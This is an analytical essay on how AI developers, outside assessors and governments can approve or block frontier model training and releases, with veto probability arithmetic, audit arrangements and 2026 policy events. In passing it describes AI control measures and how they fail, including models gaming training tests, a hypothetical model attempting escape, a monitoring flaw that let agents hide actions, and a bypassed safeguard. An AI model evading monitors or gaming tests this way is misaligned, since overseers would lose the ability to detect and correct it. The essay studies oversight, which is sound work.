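According to 卜, the safety case has to cover three layers of protection. The first is training, where staff and AI agents look for flawed exercises that a model could pass by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour to suit them. The second is the model's sealed environment, which staff repeatedly attack to find holes. The third is live monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

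That automatic pause usefully supplements the human vetoes. A veto works only if a reviewer notices a problem and is willing to annoy colleagues, whereas the pause takes effect when nobody responds. Approval is also conditional under the guidelines. If staff discover something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect at once.

The dissent addresses a weakness in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that should stand up to challenge. At OpenAI, the people who write the argument want the run to go ahead. Even if they are honest, they may spend their time collecting reasons for a conclusion they have already reached. Someone assigned to attack the argument will look for evidence elsewhere and estimate the risk without starting from the team's figure.

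However, a dissenter can only object to problems they think of. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi worries about a habit of listing dangers and answering them one by one, and doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. thezvi would also count it as an incident when a model tries something it shouldn't, even if a safeguard stops it. This would give reviewers more warnings, since otherwise a model that tried to escape 50 times and failed could look much like one that never tried.

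The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express. Feakins and colleagues define a safety case as holding only for a given context, so approval to train a model in a sealed environment shouldn't count as approval to give it to staff or customers. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. By 18 November, it listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

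OpenAI's committee can read these safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them, but no veto is described for either. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, internal councils review and approve the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

| Body | What it can block | What it can't block | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A release | A training run, in 卜's account of the guidelines | Announcement of September 2024; agreements of October 2025 |
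| OpenAI's research lead or vice-president, head of safety and chief scientist | A large reinforcement learning run, each of them alone | Internal use or release, which the guidelines don't cover | Guidelines of 28 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports | A training run or a release, except through directors it elects | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.2, 29 April 2026 |
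| Google DeepMind's councils | A response plan for a model that has reached an alert threshold | A model that hasn't reached one | Comparison published in 2025 |

### What extra vetoes buy, and what they cost

In an example with invented numbers, three reviewers examine every model, and each holds a veto. Each reviewer catches 60% of unsafe models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

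If any one of the three can veto, a model is released only when all three pass it. An unsafe model passes all three 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) and a safe model 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so they block 93.6% of unsafe models and 27.1% of safe ones.

If a majority must object, at least two of the three reviewers have to spot the same problem. For an unsafe model, the chance of exactly two objections is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 and the chance of three is 0.6³, which add up to 64.8%. For a safe model, replacing 0.6 with 0.1 and 0.4 with 0.9 gives 2.8%.

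| Rule | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three can veto, independent errors | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| Either rule with three reviewers, errors always coincide | 60% | 10% |

The value of the veto depends on how common unsafe models are. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are unsafe. Compared with a majority vote, the veto stops about three more unsafe models and holds up about 22 more safe ones, or between seven and eight safe models for each extra unsafe one. That seems worthwhile if an unsafe release could kill thousands of people and a wrongly blocked model comes out a month late. But if only one model in 100 is unsafe, the veto holds up more than 80 safe models for each extra unsafe one it stops. A company might still accept that, but its customers and staff would probably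 come to expect false alarms from the reviewers.

The last row of the table weakens the case for internal vetoes the most, because if the three always make the same mistakes, they are no better than a single reviewer, whatever the voting rule. In practice, their errors probably fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. If their errors coincide for half of all models and are independent for the rest, giving each of them a veto blocks about 77% of unsafe models and 19% of safe ones.

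OpenAI's three reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes. They are all senior managers of one company, they read the same safety case, and a delay hurts the company that pays them. If the training team never tested for a danger, none of the reviewers will read about it. The dissent might help by giving them something the training team didn't choose to write, though all three then depend on a single dissenter. thezvi recommends vetoes for the board and technical staff as well, and the best reason for this may be that they would make different mistakes.

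Adding reviewers can also make each one less careful, because someone who knows that two colleagues will check the same model may skim the file. If each reviewer's catch rate drops from 60% to 30%, three independent vetoes stop 65.7% of unsafe models, only slightly more than the 60% that one careful reviewer would stop alone. A company could limit this by making every reviewer write down a judgment before seeing the others' judgments.

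### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

A veto on paper may not work in practice. Reviewers may get the file an hour before the deadline, or executives may describe a launch as a minor update so that nobody has to review it. Banks and other large companies look for such problems with a system called the three lines of defence. The first line is the managers who run a risky activity and have to control its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those managers. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two do their jobs, and it reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines.

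At an AI developer, the team that trains a model would be the first line and the safety staff the second. The third, internal audit, is often missing. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that developers pay outsiders to test particular models and security measures, but saw little evidence that anyone checks how a company as a whole makes its safety decisions.

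Auditors can examine a model's abilities and behaviour, the technical systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance, including release gates and powers to override a decision. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most, slow launches and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and stay useful longer, because companies rarely change who has the authority to decide.

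This difference matters because these companies release models so often. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three would be released between yearly audits. Auditors on that schedule can't approve or block each model, but they can check whether reviewers of the last three launches had all the test results, how long they had to read them, and what happened to every objection. If a board learned that its veto holders typically had a day to read 200 pages, it would know it had a problem, even if all three models had turned out fine.

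In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its own policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less capable than it was. The company judged that none of this had put the safety of its models at more than minimal risk. That may well be right, but the same company broke the rules, found the breaches and decided how much they mattered. Having auditors who report to the board find and assess breaches would at least separate that work from the people who committed them.

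Internal audit has some of the weaknesses of an internal veto. In-house auditors are employees of the company they audit, while outside firms are more independent but increase the risk that secrets leak. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists and gives them tiered access. They also cite a warning from Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit at AI companies, that real independence is hard to keep in fast-moving firms run by their founders. Auditors also report broken gates to the board rather than blocking anything themselves, so the board has to be willing to fix them.

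### The test of November 2023

OpenAI's board once used a much greater power than a launch veto. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed Altman as chief executive and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the company, so investors could not vote to stop the removal.

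The board still failed to keep Altman out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On 21 November the company announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, and he later joined the Safety and Security Committee.

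The aftermath of Altman's removal from OpenAI is strong evidence that writing a power into a company's rules is not enough. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* observes that, in theory, whoever can overrule a decision really makes it. The directors had the legal authority to remove Altman as chief executive, but the company couldn't function without its staff and its main supplier of computing power, and both sided with him. Within a week, three of the four directors were leaving the board.

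The episode doesn't closely resemble a dispute at an approval gate, though, because the directors weren't trying to stop a particular model. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Safety played a larger part in the later account of Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board's first problem was a lack of accurate information about what it was supposed to oversee, and a veto wouldn't have solved that.

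Firing a popular chief executive is also far more drastic than postponing a product. The directors gave staff one vague sentence to explain a decision that put everyone's job and shares in doubt. A committee that delays a model for six weeks and publishes the test results that worried it puts much less at risk and gives staff a fuller explanation. Employees might complain, but it's difficult to imagine 700 of them resigning over it. A veto may therefore restrain a chief executive better than the power to fire, because directors can use it more than once without wrecking the company.

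A committee's power to veto a release still depends on the board's power to remove the chief executive. If a chief executive released a model despite a veto, the directors could go to court or call on the attorneys general, but that might take weeks. The quickest remedy would be to remove the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, and the directors would have to deal with the same staff and investors.

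The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published a month after Altman's return, let the new board reverse his decisions on releases, The Edge Singapore reported. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* asked how the company would ensure that directors felt able to press this "overrule button". The 2025 agreements partly answer that question because directors who use the power can now cite a written commitment to two attorneys general.

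Anthropic's Trust has not faced a comparable test. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, was confident in November 2023 that events like those at OpenAI couldn't happen there, partly because directors the Trust elects still have duties to shareholders. His argument was meant to reassure people who feared another sudden dismissal, but it is less reassuring to anyone relying on those directors to stop a profitable launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

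## The case for independent outside assessors

Everyone who might hold a veto inside a company depends on that company for a salary, a board seat or the evidence they use to decide. Supporters of outside assessment want the judgement to come from someone with no stake in the launch, because customers, governments and the public have to rely on it and can't check for themselves whether a model's safeguards work. Shareholders can't easily check a company's accounts either, and they expect an outside auditor to do so, however honest the finance director may be.

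Developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) recommends third-party assessment to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots. An assessor that chooses its own tests may find a danger that all the company's reviewers missed.

An outside assessor can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A head of safety at one of those companies would not get that access at the other three.

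Supporters think private specialists would keep up with the technology better than a ministry would. Specialists can replace a test as soon as models outgrow it, without waiting for a new regulation, and they can raise money quickly. METR received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*.

The claim about speed is weaker than the claim about independence, because at least one government already has its own specialists. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) credits Britain's AI Security Institute with "immense technical expertise". The institute still couldn't properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. A private firm with the same access couldn't have tested them properly either.

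### What the new laws and agreements require

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their competence and propose their own benchmarks and methods, which leaves them free to update their tests.

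The law lets these organisations accept market-rate payment from the developers they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). They must also reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, which must cover conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports.

The state decides who may call themselves an independent verification organisation, but developers choose whether to hire one and which one. The law explicitly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model, and nothing in it obliges a developer to act on a bad finding. If someone later sues over harm, a court can treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive. The organisations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, governance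 and funding, rather than on whether any particular model is safe.

The first version of the bill was much stronger. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies that could certify models and withdraw the certificate from any that fell short. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. It would also have made lax certifiers valuable to them, since every certificate would have brought the same protection. Legislators dropped both the certificate and the presumption.

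The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors on a public state registry may sell or carry out the audits the law covers from 1 January 2029. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are working on its audit. Earlier drafts also banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final summary mentions no such period, so an auditor could apparently apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

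Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which provides for annual audits from 2028. These audits would be too infrequent to serve as an approval gate for each model.

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public. The developers choose these evaluators themselves. They can skip the independent evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. Developers use the results as evidence when they decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable.

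The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also promises outside scrutiny. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has described its part as a commitment to "independent assessments of our safety controls".

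None of these arrangements settles which standards auditors should use to assess a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, and if auditors adopt its standards, they will be examining those companies against rules the companies helped write. California's SB 813 creates some of the same overlap by requiring its working groups on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts.

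### From remote testing to work inside the companies

Until recently, most outside assessors examined models remotely. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it send questions to the finished model and to a version without safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about its own safety claims. METR (2026) disclosed in its summary that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the summary.

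Remote testing can show how a model behaves, but not whether the company's own monitoring would catch it misbehaving. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to try the same at OpenAI. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

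The OpenAI exercise is good evidence for outside assessment, because two visiting researchers found problems in three weeks that the company's own staff had not fixed. But OpenAI controlled much of the process. Its staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI's devices and couldn't take them off the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

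During the same summer, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR (2026) acknowledged changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Such edits can make a report more accurate, but readers can't easily tell which changes improved its accuracy and which made it more favourable to OpenAI.

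In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could in principle follow a model through training, testing and internal use, instead of first examining it shortly before launch.

Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff this access, while withholding some secrets. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misalignment in October and one on automated research in November. It had done similar reviews before the pledge, and its list of publications up to 5 November doesn't identify either of the two new ones as the work of embedded staff. Outsiders could not yet clearly credit any public report to the pledge, though it may have changed a good deal inside Anthropic.

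### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The terms, which thezvi quotes at length, differ considerably between assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Time and staff | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, which OpenAI may ask to redact |
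| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase; no dates or staff numbers in thezvi's account | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | No dates or staff numbers in thezvi's account | Some lessons; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

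Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that hard testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Apollo gets code, training data and records of reinforcement learning runs, and can question a model at intermediate stages of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold material because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unflattering.

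The rule on redactions is similar. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the conclusion is bad for the company. Apollo can tell readers that something is missing and how that affects its findings, so on this point the terms are better than those METR and Redwood accepted in the summer.

Conversations with employees come under a stricter rule. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from a log. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but gives the company a say in whether Apollo can publish the kind of information outsiders are least likely to find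 in documents.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with doubts about a model might well keep quiet as a result.

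METR has a narrower subject but more freedom. It can set its own priorities for examining the training run, and it gets samples of the model at different stages and records from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this examination is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. A second METR assessment, of the monitoring system, depends on an agreement about its scope.

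### How far the terms fall short of the pledge

Few of the critics object to the assessors themselves. thezvi calls them credible partners and welcomes the work, which no law required OpenAI to arrange. But he argues that short pilots with limited access don't meet Altman's promise. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator.

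Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None has access to OpenAI's Slack, where staff discuss their work. Those messages may show doubts that a team left out of its safety case.

In October, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, warned the company's oversight bodies that their firing might become an excuse for giving outsiders less access. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they urged OpenAI to keep the September pledge. After the November announcement, Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution. But Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging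 Face inquiry, so he knows better than most what outside investigators need.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The second stage with Transluce, which is still only planned, lends some support to the expectation of deeper relationships because it would cover how test results inform release decisions. That would bring an outside assessor close to an approval gate for the first time under these agreements.

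### Assessors can report but not block

As of November 2026, no outside assessor is known to hold a veto over the release of a frontier model. SB 813 doesn't create one, and the published terms of OpenAI's four agreements don't mention one. A private contract could contain such a clause, but a developer that had given up so much control would have good reason to advertise it.

Recent launches also suggest that developers don't wait for a favourable opinion. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*), and Anthropic released the model anyway. If the launch had required a certificate, Anthropic would have had to find another assessor or hold the model back. OpenAI likewise launched GPT-5.5 although the British institute hadn't been able to verify the model's final safeguards.

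The November agreements didn't delay a launch either. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 21 November, days after signing them and long before Apollo's four months or Transluce's six weeks could have ended. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI itself determined that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the latter a first for a public release. The assessors' work may shape later models, but OpenAI released this one on its own judgement.

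A report can still make a difference. Halden, the invented developer, wants to release a model whose filter let through 12 of 400 attacks. Suppose an outside assessor repeats the test with better attackers, who get through 60 times. If the assessor can publish that figure before Monday, customers may hesitate and the board may intervene. If the figure appears in March, with half the evidence blacked out, it will be too late to affect this model, though it will help people judge Halden's next one.

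A developer could therefore give assessors more influence without giving them a veto. It could promise to wait for their report before launching and to publish a reply to every serious objection. Executives would still make the decision, but they would have to read any objections first. The developer would also need to set a deadline for the report.

### Limited access, few assessors and dependence on the client

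Companies limit access partly because they fear that assessors will take secrets to rivals, CNA reported. The worry has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. An assessor with free access to four laboratories would be an attractive target for spies.

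Technical measures can resolve some of this conflict. Assessors can work on company devices that never leave the building, as they did at OpenAI. Cryptography can also protect the assessor's secrets. In one system that Google DeepMind staff described, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the prompts stops a developer from training its model to pass those exact tests, but it doesn't help an assessor find out what the staff are worried about.

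Another approach is to state plainly how much an assessor could see. AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026 under former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Such a scale would prevent readers from mistaking a six-week study for a full inspection.

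The shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. Until recently, an embedded exercise often involved one researcher from each organisation for three weeks, and the same few names appear on most of the published assessments. The EU code's exception for developers who can't find an evaluator suggests its drafters expected a shortage. Assessors also compete with developers for staff. For example, Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI.

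Supporters reply that demand for assessors will create a supply of them, as company law created work for accountants. California's long lead times fit that plan. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. However, a rule requiring an outside certificate now would either delay nearly every launch or push new, inexperienced firms into approving models they didn't understand.

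The last objection is that assessors depend on the companies they judge. METR avoids the most obvious form of dependence by refusing payment, as its *Featured Research* notes, though it accepts free access and computing credits. For the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of credits, which the investigators spent on a model from the family that had taken part in the attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Goodfire has closer ties to OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thezvi thinks its assessment looks much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour.

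A developer that chooses its own assessor can also look for a favourable one, even if every firm is honest. Suppose four firms are qualified to examine an unsafe model, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it, independently of the others. If the developer picks one at random, the model passes 20% of the time. If it can learn all four firms' views before hiring one, the model passes whenever at least one firm would approve it, which is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59% of the time. SB 813's ban on paying for a particular result doesn't prevent this, because no firm has changed its opinion for money.

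OpenAI's four assessors mostly look at different things, so one can't easily correct another's mistake. Using several at once would help if they all answered the same question. Even if they refuse fees, they still need the company's permission to come back. METR still has to agree the scope of its second assessment and Transluce hopes for eight more weeks, so both have something to lose from a quarrel over the first report. A legal right of access would relieve that pressure, but SB 813 doesn't grant one.

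## The case for government permission

An outside assessor sees only as much of a model as its developer allows. A government can give its own testers access by law, and it can forbid a launch. Supporters of government permission want governments to do both for the most capable models.

The most basic argument from supporters of government permission is that most of the people a bad release would hurt are not customers and never agreed to the developer's terms. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack may never have heard of the model involved. People usually let elected governments decide how much risk strangers may impose on them, as with factories or dams, because voters can at least remove a government, which they can't do with a chief executive, a trustee or an auditor.

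The argument from consent doesn't quite justify requiring government approval for each model, though. A parliament could set a legal limit on risk, leave companies to meet it and punish those that didn't, and the public would still have had its say. Supporters of approval also have to argue that punishment comes too late when one release could kill thousands of people and the developer couldn't pay for the damage.

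Supporters also argue that only a state can make every developer wait. Suppose Halden, the invented developer with the leaky filter, has one rival with the same problem. Each would save $50 million in legal claims by waiting six weeks to fix its filter, but a company that waited alone would lose $300 million of sales to the other. Whatever the other does, each does better by launching on Monday, even though both would be $50 million better off if both waited. A private promise to wait would be easy to break and might violate competition law, whereas a legal requirement would make both companies wait. But a state can bind only the developers within its reach, so the United States can't order a Chinese company to delay a model.

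Some of the evidence is also secret. An intelligence agency may know which software flaws foreign hackers are using and can test whether a model finds them, but it can't share that knowledge with a private firm whose staff have no security clearance. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

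### Third Way's proposal and the agency that might do the work

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review of frontier models and a ban on releasing any that fail. He objects to the current voluntary reviews mainly because developers can withdraw at any time. He points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Cars are the weakest of these comparisons, because American carmakers certify their own new cars as meeting federal standards, and the regulator mostly steps in afterwards.

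Sexton denies that he wants to give the government a standing veto over releases, arguing that it already has one. Under his proposal, a reviewer could still block a model but would follow a known process, and any decision would be limited in time and, as far as possible, reversible.

One candidate for the job is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the US Commerce Department that tests models developers choose to submit. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. CAISI's budget is $15 million, about a fifth of what donors committed to METR in six months. Sexton thinks CAISI needs at least $100 million a year, the amount in the original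 draft of the Great American AI Act.

A government agency could use classified information easily, but Sexton worries that it would be slow. Developers release new models every few months, while drug regulators can take years. He also thinks it is dangerous to give one branch of government power over every launch, since a president could use that power for reasons other than safety.

His alternative is for the government to license private auditors. They might work faster and be harder for politicians to control, but the developers would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting access to secret information. An underfunded agency would be a problem here too, because someone in government has to judge whether the auditors are competent.

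Developers have also made proposals. In October 2026, Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could seek a model's suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge.

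Anthropic's draft is much less strict than a licensing requirement. A developer could launch without permission, and the government would have to prove its case in court to stop it. Anthropic also had its own reason to want a judge involved, since the government had forced it to withdraw two models that summer without going to court.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May 2026 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The abandoned draft would have given the government 90 days of access to a new model. The final order cut this to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government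 access to frontier models*.

Trump signed the final version on 2 June 2026, according to the order itself and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government's official journal published it on 5 June.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives three departments 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI.

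The agencies first develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The NSA director then decides, in consultation with other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The definition does not include the ability to help make biological weapons, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

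A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release comes before the public release, which many summaries mistakenly use as the end of the 30 days. The developer and the government choose the partners together, so that organizations such as hospitals, banks or utilities can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

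All of this is voluntary. The order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It sets no pass mark and doesn't explain what should happen if a model does badly. On paper, a developer could hand over a model, learn that it was dangerously good at hacking into power stations, and still release it.

The president couldn't have gone much further by himself. According to Just Security, a legal publication, he needed an existing law or a new one from Congress to require licenses, and the order invokes no such law. Supporters of government permission therefore can't treat the order as a first version of what they want. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model by other means.

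### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop foreign nationals from using two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass a model's safeguards. It decided that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

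The department relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department tell a particular company by letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect when the company gets the letter, so the department doesn't have to publish a regulation or invite comments.

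It is unclear how well export law fits an AI model. Anthropic hadn't shipped its models anywhere; customers sent requests and received text from Anthropic's computers. Harvard Law Review notes that the law hasn't settled whether a reply to someone abroad counts as an export. No court had to decide the question because Anthropic complied.

The decision also involved fewer officials than the review process in the June order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order against Anthropic and that none had needed to. According to Sexton, another company triggered the order when it found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety tests. He asks whether the same warning about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model with similar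 abilities, would have led to the same order.

The officials may still have been right. A flaw that let people use a public model for skilled hacking would be a good reason to act within hours, and a slow consultation among six agencies could have made things worse. But the government published no evidence, so nobody outside it could tell whether the response was justified or an overreaction. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department at the time, which made it hard to dispel suspicion of a political motive.

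Lutnick ended the restrictions in a letter of 30 June, telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The legal restriction had lasted 18 days, though some accounts count 19, and Anthropic planned to restore access on 1 July. Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, but Sexton complains that the administration never explained which changes had made the models safe. Other developers could learn little about how to avoid the same treatment.

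### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June but instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was doing it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reproduces these statements.

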